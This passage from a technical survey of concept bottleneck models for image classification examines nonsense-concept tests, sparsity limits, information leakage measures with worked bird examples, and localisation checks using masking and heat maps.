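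In these models, the concept layer learned to reproduce a vision-language model's scores for the nonsense concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead drew the concept layer's weights at random, froze them and trained only the final classifier. They compared the resulting models with CBMs of the same size whose concept layers had learned from labelled images, CLIP's scores or Grounding DINO's labels. On CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and CUB, the CBMs with trained concept layers were only marginally more accurate than those with random ones.

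They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the random scores. As they added units, the reconstruction error fell and the classification accuracy approached that of a model with no bottleneck. This supports the explanation that the classifier recovers information about the original features, but doesn't show that it reconstructs them in full.

De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept in a CUB model with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". They included the word "bird" so that the labelling model would detect the phrase in at least some photographs. With VLG-CBM's usual labelling, the model using random phrases nearly matched the original network's accuracy of 76.7%, even when a prediction relied on only one or two of them.

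This happens because VLG-CBM runs its detector for a concept only on images of the classes whose lists include it. If "bird pizza" is only on the cardinal's list, a unit that learns that concept's labels learns to recognise cardinals. Since the labels themselves contain information about the class, this can happen even with few units and without two linear layers multiplying into one.

When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy dropped considerably for both real and random concepts. Real concepts now did slightly better than random ones when few concepts contributed to each prediction. When three to five concepts contributed, M-CBM's real concepts had a clearer advantage over random words, but at ten or more the accuracies were similar. A developer who runs the nonsense test should repeat the labelling step as well as the training, because reusing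 the old labels under new names would not change the result.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Since random units need to work in large combinations, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. To reach a target NEC, they train the final classifier with a series of penalties, take the version closest to the target and delete the smallest weights until the model reaches it. They recommend an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision.

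The limit on the number of concepts has to apply to the classifier itself, because showing only the five largest weights of a less sparse model can be misleading. Cutting the label-free CBM for CUB down to those weights changed 49% of its predictions, compared with 0.12% for a VLG-CBM trained with an NEC of 5.

The table gives the accuracy at this limit, with an untrained random concept layer for comparison.

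| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intended. On CIFAR-100, the random layer is 27 points behind the label-free CBM, but the gap almost disappears when the classifier can combine many units. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which arranges concepts in a hierarchy of smaller bottlenecks, also finds that accuracy with random concepts falls as the elastic-net penalty reduces the number in use.

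The last row is an exception. With a backbone trained on CUB, random units beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. They are still ahead, at 73.4% against 69.1%, when accuracy is averaged over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts. The comparison somewhat favours the random layer because it has 512 units, more than twice as many as a typical label-free CBM for CUB. But with a CLIP backbone, random units reach only 25.4% under the same limit. This is probably because a network trained on the 200 species already separates them so well that a few arbitrary mixtures of its features can tell them apart.

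VLG-CBM's lead is also hard to interpret. On CUB with the ResNet-18, its accuracy at an NEC of 5 is nearly the same as its average over the six limits. Srivastava and colleagues present this stability as a strength, but De Santis and colleagues see it as a sign that the units encode the class, and their results with random phrases support that reading. NEC counts the units a class uses but doesn't measure how much information each unit carries. A unit that responded only to cardinals could identify them at an NEC of 1, whatever it was named.

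De Santis and colleagues also object that NEC restricts the total number of concepts too much when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts, even if images of the same class look very different and need different explanations. They propose measuring the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. For each image and class, they compute each concept's contribution, which is the absolute value of its score times its weight. They then count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, and average this count over all images and classes. If the threshold is raised to 100%, NCC equals NEC.

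The next table gives their accuracies at an NCC of 5 and averaged over the six levels from 5 to 30. In this version of VLG-CBM, the detector looks for every concept in every image.

| Model | CUB, NCC = 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM, all images labelled | 69.1% | 72.3% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
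| Original network | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

When the class lists no longer shape the labels, VLG-CBM reaches 69.1% on CUB with five contributing concepts. Srivastava and colleagues' random layer reached 68.9% with five nonzero weights per class, also on a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. The NCC limit is slightly more lenient than the limit on nonzero weights. Even so, these results are not evidence that the detector's concepts help identify these birds any better than random directions do.

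M-CBM is the most accurate model in the table, but its concepts come from the features the backbone already uses to classify, so they should predict well whether or not GPT-4.1 named them correctly. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since CBMs trained on random words are still far more accurate than chance.

### Making the concept layer nonlinear

Tapli and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by replacing the linear concept layer with two layers and a ReLU between them. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The concept scores become

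c = W₂ ReLU(W₁ f),

and the model is no longer a linear classifier on the backbone's features.

With this change, the choice of list did affect accuracy. On ImageNet100, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, and the results varied more between training runs. The non-linear layer also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% for the linear version to 82.3%. To compensate, Tapli and colleagues added distillation, training the final classifier to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier on the original features, which raised accuracy to about 85.5%.

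The model in the nonsense test used distillation, so a loss of 25 points leaves its accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. The model therefore keeps most of its accuracy even when the concepts have nothing to do with the images.

Tapli and colleagues write that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but the mathematics doesn't support this. The ReLU comes before the concept scores, so W₂ and the final classifier V are still two linear layers in a row:

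V W₂ ReLU(W₁ f) = (V W₂) ReLU(W₁ f).

If there are enough concept units, V can undo W₂ and recover the intermediate values. With two intermediate units per feature, these values can preserve all of the original features, since any number f equals ReLU(f) − ReLU(−f).

The 25-point loss must therefore depend on what the layer learns. One plausible explanation is that W₁ keeps whatever helps predict the concept scores and discards some of the rest. CLIP-like scores for "four wheels" or "a long tail" vary with the class of the image, so a layer trained on them keeps a lot of information about classes. Scores for random strings probably vary much less with the class.

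If this explanation is right, the test measures how much information the scores for the whole list provide about the classes. It can't show that a unit tracks the concept it is named after. If the developer swapped the names "crest" and "red belly" after training, the model would still outperform one trained on Roman-law terms by the same margin.

A nonlinear layer wouldn't fix VLG-CBM's problem either, because any kind of layer trained on labels restricted to one class learns to recognise that class. Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models still need to be examined for leakage.

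### Comparing accuracy over time

If a CBM can classify well with nonsense concepts, higher accuracy is weak evidence of better concepts. The published figures also mix the effects of changes in method and changes in backbone. The table compares the 2023 label-free CBM with its original networks, with a sparse classifier placed directly on the same features, and with the best models of Tapli and colleagues.

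| Dataset | Standard network | Sparse classifier on features | Label-free CBM, 2023 | Tapli and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% | 92.5% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% | 81.6% |

In 2023, the label-free CBM came within about five percentage points of the standard network's accuracy on every dataset. It also beat the sparse classifier on raw features on three of the five datasets, with both using 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. A small number of units trained on CLIP's scores can evidently be more useful than a similarly small number of raw features.

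For CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues replaced the older backbones with Perception Encoder, a 2025 vision model that produces much stronger image features. The effect is clearest on ImageNet100, where they tested both backbones with CLIP's scores as targets. Moving from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder raised the CBM's accuracy from 89.2% to 95.8%. A linear classifier with no concepts also improved, from 91.3% to 96.6%, so most of the CBM's gain came from the features.

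For CUB, the paper names ResNet-18 as the backbone in the main text but Perception Encoder in the supplement. Perception Encoder is more likely, since the standard ResNet-18 reaches only 76.7% on this dataset and the new model reaches 86.7%.

De Santis and colleagues provide a better comparison because they reran the label-free CBM in 2026 on the same kind of ResNet-50 as M-CBM. On ImageNet, M-CBM was ten points more accurate than the label-free CBM at an NCC of 5, and less than five points more accurate on average over the six NCC levels.

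To find out how much of such a gain depends on the concepts, a developer would need to compare each model with a version that uses a random list of concepts. Both versions should have the same backbone, number of units and limit on contributing concepts, and their labels should come from the same procedure. Several random lists are better than one, because Tapli and colleagues' results with irrelevant concepts varied so much between runs.

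## Measuring what else the concept scores carry

When a classifier can identify birds from the scores of units with nonsense names, those scores must contain information about the species that the names don't account for. This is leakage, which means information in the scores that the true concept values don't contain. It can also occur when the names make sense. Leaked information can be about the class (task leakage) or about other concepts (inter-concept leakage).

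### Two formulas and four birds

Both kinds of leakage are amounts of information, measured in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y before anyone sees the scores. For four equally common species it is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

Moreau and colleagues and Alshami and colleagues both use a measure of task leakage that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. For a unit with score ĉᵢ and true concept value cᵢ, the concept-task leakage is

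CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The subtraction is needed because a real crest does say something about the species, and only the excess counts as leakage. The inter-concept leakage between two units is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

Suppose that a model sees four species equally often and gives every bird of a species the same scores.

| Species | True crest | "Crest" score | True red belly | "Red belly" score |
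|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cardinal | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar waxwing | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet tanager | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| American crow | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the "crest" unit classifies every bird correctly. The true crest label provides 1 bit about the species, since it narrows four candidates to two. The score has a different value for each species, so it provides both bits, and the CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The true crest label also gives no information about the belly, but whether the score is 0.9 or 0.8 does. The crest and belly scores share 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

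Even a linear classifier can use this. Suppose that, for a crest score s, it computes totals of 0 for crow, s − 0.15 for tanager, 2s − 0.65 for waxwing and 3s − 1.5 for cardinal. The correct species then gets the highest total for each of the four birds. The crest would be the only explanation given for each prediction, although having a crest doesn't distinguish a cardinal from a waxwing.

### Why a correct concept can still leak

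A concept unit's score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Thresholding the score keeps only which side of the boundary the image is on, but the classifier usually receives the distance too. That distance can depend on anything that moves an image towards or away from the boundary.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows with four clusters of points that concept scores can help predict the class even when the true concept cannot. The concept is present above a line and absent below it, and each side has one cluster from each of the two classes, so knowing whether the concept is present does not help predict the class. But the clusters lie at different distances from the line, and a classifier that compared each score with its three nearest neighbours reached 85.6% accuracy.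 With thresholded scores, it reached 49.5%, about as good as guessing.

The classes alternate along the score, and a linear classifier can divide this score at only one point, so it could get at most three of the four clusters right. How much leaked information a model can use therefore depends on its final classifier. An auditor who tests for leakage with a more flexible classifier may find information that the model doesn't use.

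### The first demonstrations

Researchers first noticed leakage in jointly trained models, where the class error directly trains the concept units to carry class information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs when the concept units are trained first, without class labels, as in the label-free CBM.

One dataset has two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and two classes. A network given the true concepts predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy. A network trained on the concept scores reached 95.9%, even though the concept units were right only 87.0% of the time. That is close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. The scores were so useful because they were a mildly distorted copy of the two features, and the border between the classes was still easy to find when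 they were plotted.

The amount of leakage also depended on whether the units' outputs passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1. With the sigmoid, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy shouldn't be treated as a property of its concept list.

Their best-known demonstration classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts are always absent and their true values can't help. The concept scores still allowed 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a 4" score than one that doesn't, and this resemblance is related to whether the digit is odd. Lockhart and colleagues describe the experiment as using "is a 3" and "is a 4", the concepts in their own version,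 where they measured 67.3% accuracy with graded scores and 50.5% with thresholded ones.

In a third experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept units for only two of them. Someone who knows only the signs of those two numbers is certain of the class when the signs agree and has to guess when they differ, which gives 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%, and each of its two units predicted the third number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

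### What hard bottlenecks prevent and what they cost

A bottleneck is soft if the classifier receives graded scores and hard if it receives only yes-or-no values. The label-free CBM has a soft bottleneck. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues compared three hard and three soft models, all trained on human concept labels with a ResNet-50 backbone. The hard models had almost no task leakage on any of the three datasets, while the soft ones consistently had more.

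The hard models also had higher purity. For each true concept, Alshami and colleagues measure how well every unit agrees with it and subtract the second-best agreement from the best. Purity is the average of these gaps, so it is low when several units track the same concept. Unlike ICL, purity doesn't subtract the natural correlations between concepts, so it can be low even without leakage. For example, if black wings usually come with a black back, a perfect unit for either concept will also agree fairly well with the other.

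The accuracy cost of a hard bottleneck varied enormously.

| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (ImageNet photographs with labelled parts) | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 coarse concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concept values reaches about 12% accuracy. The soft models predict the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, and their class accuracy is about 60 percentage points higher than that classifier's. Most of the class information in their concept scores must therefore come from leakage, which concept accuracy does not measure.

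CTL can understate such a problem because it averages leakage measured one unit at a time. With 158 equally common classes, H(y) is 7.3 bits, so a CTL of 0.02 is about 0.15 bits per unit, which seems negligible. But if 40 units each leaked a different 0.15 bits, together they would leak 5.8 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify the class.

The near-zero leakage of hard models on CUB is also less informative than it seems, because all birds of a species share the same concept labels. A yes-or-no output can't contain more information about the species than the label does, unless the output is positive at a different rate than the label. A unit that used the species to infer whether a bird has a crest would therefore have a CTL of zero.

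### Shuffling the concept labels

*CBM-Bench* measures leakage only for models with human concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a test that also works for label-free CBMs. The test shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that a cardinal might get the labels of a truck, and retrains the model. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the image and its class, a model that classifies only by what its concepts mean should fall to chance accuracy.

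On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, an ordinary hard CBM and Park's model fell to 1.0%. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts, scored 5.0%. The label-free CBM reached 65.3% when trained on shuffled CLIP scores, slightly more than the 64.8% it reached with the real scores.

This is strong evidence that the label-free CBM's accuracy doesn't depend on what its concepts mean, but it doesn't measure how much the properly trained units leak. Shuffled CLIP scores give a unit nothing to learn, so its output probably differs only slightly and arbitrarily between images. The label-free CBM magnifies those differences by rescaling every unit to the same spread, and the classifier can combine hundreds of them. In a hard model, such small differences rarely change a "no" into a "yes". Park also had to switch off the label-free CBM's cut-off, which would otherwise have deleted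 every unit. The cut-off therefore protects against such meaningless targets, but not against class information in meaningful ones.

Park's second test replaces the model's concept scores with reference values. This raised the hard models' accuracy and sharply lowered the label-free CBM's, as expected if the label-free CBM's classifier relies on details of the scores that the replacement removes. But the reference values on this dataset come from CLIP, so the test can't show whether the units match what is in the pictures.

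### How estimates of leakage go wrong

CTL and ICL require true concept values, and CTL also requires class labels. Shuffling requires neither human concept labels nor an estimate of mutual information. However, the developer has to retrain the model, and the result gives no information about individual units.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for graded scores. The simplest method sorts the scores into bins and counts how often each class falls into each bin. With many classes and few images, chance alone makes some classes more common in some bins. With ten bins, 200 species and CUB's 5,794 test photographs, a score unrelated to the species would appear to carry about 0.22 bits of information about them, while an unrelated yes-or-no label would appear to carry only about 0.02. This difference alone produces a CTL of nearly 0.03. An auditor can correct for this by repeating the calculation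 with the class labels shuffled and subtracting the result from the original estimate.

Moreau and colleagues need an estimate that changes smoothly during training, so they replace the bins with bell curves centred on the scores. Each curve's width is 1.06 times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the fifth root of the number of images. In the four-bird example, a batch of 16 photographs per species gives a width of about 0.16. The cardinal and the waxwing are only 0.1 apart, so their curves largely overlap, and the estimated CTL is about 0.07 instead of 0.5. Estimated leakage can therefore be too high with bins or too low with wide curves.

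Comparing the accuracy of two classifiers avoids these problems. The auditor trains one on the true concept values and the other on the scores, as Mahinpei and colleagues did. If the one trained on the scores is more accurate, the scores must contain information beyond the true values. If it isn't, the model may still leak, because errors in detecting the concepts can cancel the benefit of the extra information. The comparison is also nearly useless for CUB's full list of 112 concepts, since the true values already identify almost every species and the scores can hardly improve on them.

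### Why agreement with CLIP doesn't prevent leakage

Suppose the "crest" scores in the table of four birds are CLIP's own, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A concept unit that agrees with CLIP perfectly will copy them, including the small differences that reveal the species. Its CTL is 0.5 when measured against the true crest labels, but 0 when measured against CLIP's scores, which contain the same 2 bits as the unit.

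Kazmierczak and colleagues' comparisons within and between species showed that CLIP's real scores contain a lot of class information, and the consistency loss trains units to reproduce that information.

Agreement is also imperfect in practice. A unit whose correlation with its CLIP target is 0.7 shares only about half of its variance with that target. The loss doesn't restrict what the other half depends on, so that half can contain further information about the class.

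This affects how to read Moreau and colleagues' results, because their reference values are also similarity scores, from CLIP for images and a sentence encoder for text. On N24News, a set of news articles with pictures, their baseline with the cubed cosine loss had a CTL of 0.388, compared with 0.005 for their own model, f-CBM. The 0.005 means that f-CBM's units carry hardly more class information than the similarity scores, which may already carry plenty. The 0.388 doesn't apply directly to the original label-free CBM, because Moreau and colleagues trained the baseline jointly with the classifier. They also report large concept errors for the baseline, but these are distances from the reference values, and the cubed cosine loss doesn't constrain a unit's scale.

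### Making the scores binary

The most direct remedy is to threshold the scores. A label-free CBM has no built-in threshold, so the developer needs some labelled images to set one.

Thresholding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, all points of one class lie where the concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helps identify the class. A hard model reached only 51.9% accuracy. They recovered the uncertainty by running the concept network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, thresholding each result and averaging the yes-or-no answers. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the task with odd and even digits stayed at 50.2%, with no sign of leakage. When they averaged the graded scores instead, accuracy on the digits reached 64.9%, so the thresholding has to come before the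 averaging to prevent leakage.

Park's model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but learns which ones tend to occur together, such as black wings and a black body. With CLIP's concept labels for CIFAR-100 and a CLIP backbone, it reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary hard CBM and 64.8% for the label-free CBM. A hard bottleneck can therefore lose almost no accuracy when the concept list is long, here 892 concepts for 100 classes. The design of Park's model doesn't rule out leakage, though, because it averages predictions over yes-or-no values drawn at random from the concept probabilities, so the exact probabilities still influence the result.

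Hard (yes-or-no) concepts can also carry a lot of class information without leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues sorted digit images by random, meaningless boundaries and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the true hard values predicted whether a digit was even with 78.3% accuracy, and the graded scores did so with 92.4% accuracy. Only the difference is leakage, but the concepts that gave 78.3% don't help a person understand the prediction, because they have no meaning.

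### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that CBMs leak because the usual concept loss only requires a score to predict its concept, which a score could do even if it encoded the entire image. They add an information bottleneck term, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), that penalises any information the score carries about the image once the true concept is known.

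In practice, the term is a squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A setting γ controls the strength of the pull. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences. In the example with four birds, the cardinal and the waxwing would both move towards 3 and become harder to tell apart.

Almudévar and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some known image properties out of the concept list and testing how well the scores predict them, beyond what the true concepts predict. The table shows the share of the uncertainty about these properties that the scores remove, for an ordinary CBM and for their model with the strongest γ.

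| Dataset | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, strong γ | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, strong γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The Shapes3D task is to predict an object's shape, and the concepts are its colour and size. The ordinary CBM predicted the shape with 100% accuracy from units that were supposed to represent only colour and size. With a strong penalty, accuracy fell close to 25%, which is chance for four shapes and what a model restricted to these concepts should achieve.

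With a weak γ, the extra information measured on Shapes3D dropped to 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. The measure covered only the left-out properties, which were the floor and wall colours, so it didn't detect that the scores were still leaking the shape itself.

On CIFAR-10, with concepts from the label-free CBM's list, even the strongest γ made little difference. The model predicts only about 85% of these concepts correctly. When a network can't determine whether a concept is present, the score that minimizes the squared distance lies between −3 and 3, depending on how likely the concept is. These scores are again graded, so they can leak information.

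The penalty needs true concept labels. For graded concepts, it pulls each score towards a multiple of the label, so using CLIP scores as labels would turn it into an ordinary squared-error consistency loss. That loss would remove what the units add to CLIP's scores but keep the class information those scores already contain.

Moreau and colleagues penalise task leakage itself. For each unit, their loss is

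L(leak) = {[Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)}²,

where Î is the estimate based on bell curves. Squaring the difference means that the loss also penalises units with less class information than the concept should provide. The loss starts at zero and grows during training, so that it doesn't interfere with learning the concepts.

They also replace the linear classifier with one that can give each concept a curved effect on the class. A linear classifier can't represent an effect that levels off, for example, so joint training may distort the concept scores to compensate. On N24News, this change reduced the CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. In a separate comparison, the leakage loss reduced the CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

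That drop in accuracy is small partly because the task is easy, with four news categories and 195 concepts. On 15 bird species from CUB, f-CBM with the smaller of two CLIP backbones reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a network without a bottleneck. Since the loss can miss fine differences between scores, an auditor should check the trained model with a different estimator.

### The case for keeping some leakage

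*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so images contain information about the class that the listed concepts don't cover. A model without leakage can't use that information and will be too inaccurate for most purposes, as the hard models on PartImageNet were.

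He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must consist of a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. X is the image, Y is the class, C is the true concepts and R is all the remainders.

- Sufficiency requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the remainders contain everything about the class that the concepts leave out.
- Localisation requires I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i, and Ĉ their representations. What C̄ᵢ adds about the class should match what the true concept adds.

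The second condition is hard to enforce directly. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a training term that sets all concepts to their true values and then measures the class error:

L(int) = average of class loss(f(g(x with C set to c)), y).

Here g produces the representations and f is the classifier. To make this error small, the model has to use the supplied concepts correctly and put any other useful information where the correction doesn't overwrite it. He suggests that networks also learn to localise concepts this way because it is simpler than encoding the same information twice. In one experiment, he assigned 22 neurons of an ordinary network to concepts and trained the network with this term but no concept loss. The neurons learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

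His main evidence comes from CUB with the list cut to 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM trained to avoid leakage. The concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0.

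These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to corrections, although Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that it does in some models. They are weaker evidence that the explanations remain adequate. The unnamed units raise accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they must determine many of the predictions, and 500 small weights can easily outweigh five large ones. A list of the top five concepts would look the same for both models but omit much of what determines the leaky model's answer.

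Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But such a model computes its prediction from the concept values alone, so those values explain the prediction completely, though not why the bird really belongs to its species. The leaky model is clearly better for someone who only wants accurate predictions and a partial explanation. Someone who has to check the grounds for a diagnosis may prefer a less accurate model with complete grounds, and its low accuracy is a useful warning that the list lacks important concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, a concern he considers legitimate but common to all neural networks.

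His defence doesn't apply to the label-free CBM, where each concept has a single number and no separate remainder. Correcting "crest" overwrites whatever else that number carried, and without true concept values a developer can't compute the new training term. The user can't see the leakage either, because everything in that number appears as one contribution labelled "crest". In the model with 500 unnamed units, the developer could add up those units' contributions and report how much of a prediction the named concepts don't explain.

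Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar design for future work, with an extra unnamed unit for the remaining information, to remove leakage from the named units. But adding the unit isn't enough to remove the leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a spare unit for the missing third sign, the unit didn't reliably learn that sign, and the two named units still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

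## Checking where in the image a concept unit looks

A leakage test can show that a "red beak" score contains more than the beak's colour, but not which part of the photograph the score comes from. Suppose that the birds with red beaks in the training photographs are exactly the birds with red crests. A unit that responds only to red crests would then classify every beak in those photographs correctly, and could do so with no leakage.

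The consistency loss can't prevent a unit from basing its score on the wrong part of the photograph. For each photograph and concept, it compares only the unit's score and CLIP's, and both describe the whole photograph. A "red beak" unit that scores 0.9 because of the crest has the same loss as one that scores 0.9 because of the beak. Human labels have the same limitation, because "red beak: yes" doesn't include the beak's location.

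Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, estimate how well a network can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose there are s cues, such as "red crest", each of which predicts the beak label with a reliability of at least 1 − α and appears in at least a share β of the photographs. A rule that never uses the beak can then have an error rate of at most

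α + (1 − β)ˢ,

where the second term covers photographs that contain none of the cues. With ten cues that are 98% reliable and appear in 30% of photographs, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 4.8%. The arithmetic assumes, among other things, that the cues appear independently, since ten cues that always appear together help no more than one. CUB supplies plenty of cues, because all birds of a species share the same labels.

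### Early heat maps and masking tests

Researchers first noticed the problem in heat maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made such maps for CBMs trained on CUB's human labels. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods they tried. The researchers cautioned that existing heat-map methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

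Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) used a different method in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* and found that many concept units responded to the whole bird or to its eye. A single map can therefore be misleading, because the map for "black eye" may highlight the eye when the maps for other concepts highlight it too. Their later paper, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), reports that units can learn to use distinct regions, but that the maps for all concepts were very similar when all chest x-rays of a class shared the same labels.

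Raman and colleagues blacked out parts of the image instead of using heat maps. They measured how much a concept's score changed when they masked the part it names and when they masked an unrelated part. For a standard CBM on CUB, the average changes were 0.113 and 0.107. For a label-free CBM, they were 0.053 and 0.052, so covering the beak affected the "beak" units hardly more than covering some other part. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after they masked the tail.

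The result was very different on artificial images of triangles and squares, where the shape in one position doesn't help predict the shape in another. Covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500, and covering an irrelevant one changed it by 0.052. Correlated concepts are therefore a large part of the problem. Raman and colleagues could still push the same network's scores from one extreme to the other by optimising the pixels outside the relevant shape, but ordinary photographs don't contain the patterns this produces.

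### The pointing game

The energy pointing game turns a heat map into a number, the share of the heat that falls on the labelled region. It requires an image in which someone has outlined the region that shows the concept. The auditor computes the concept unit's heat map, sets negative values to zero, and divides the heat inside the outline by the total:

score = Σ M(p) A⁺(p) / Σ A⁺(p).

Here p runs over the positions in the image, A⁺ is the heat map without its negative values, and M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside.

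Suppose that a coarse heat map for "red beak" has nine cells and the beak fills the top middle one.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2 | **0.6** (beak) | −0.3 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The positive values add up to 3.0, so the score is 0.6 / 3.0 = 20%. A map that spread its heat evenly would score 11%, because the beak fills one cell in nine. A score is therefore only meaningful relative to the size of the region.

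In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues ran this pointing game on six kinds of CBM trained on human concept labels. On CUB, five had concept accuracies of 95% or 96%, and the sixth, by Almudévar and colleagues, had 72%. The six models' pointing scores ranged from 26% to 40%, so most of the heat fell outside the labelled regions.

These figures come from Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method that uses a late layer of the backbone that still has a spatial grid. It weights each feature in that layer by the feature's average influence on the concept score, adds up the weighted values at each position, and keeps the positive totals. In a standard ResNet-50, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. A beak can be smaller than one cell, in which case even a unit that used only the beak would lose points.

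Alshami and colleagues repeated the measurement with two pixel-level methods. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its influence on the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer map of pixel influences.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

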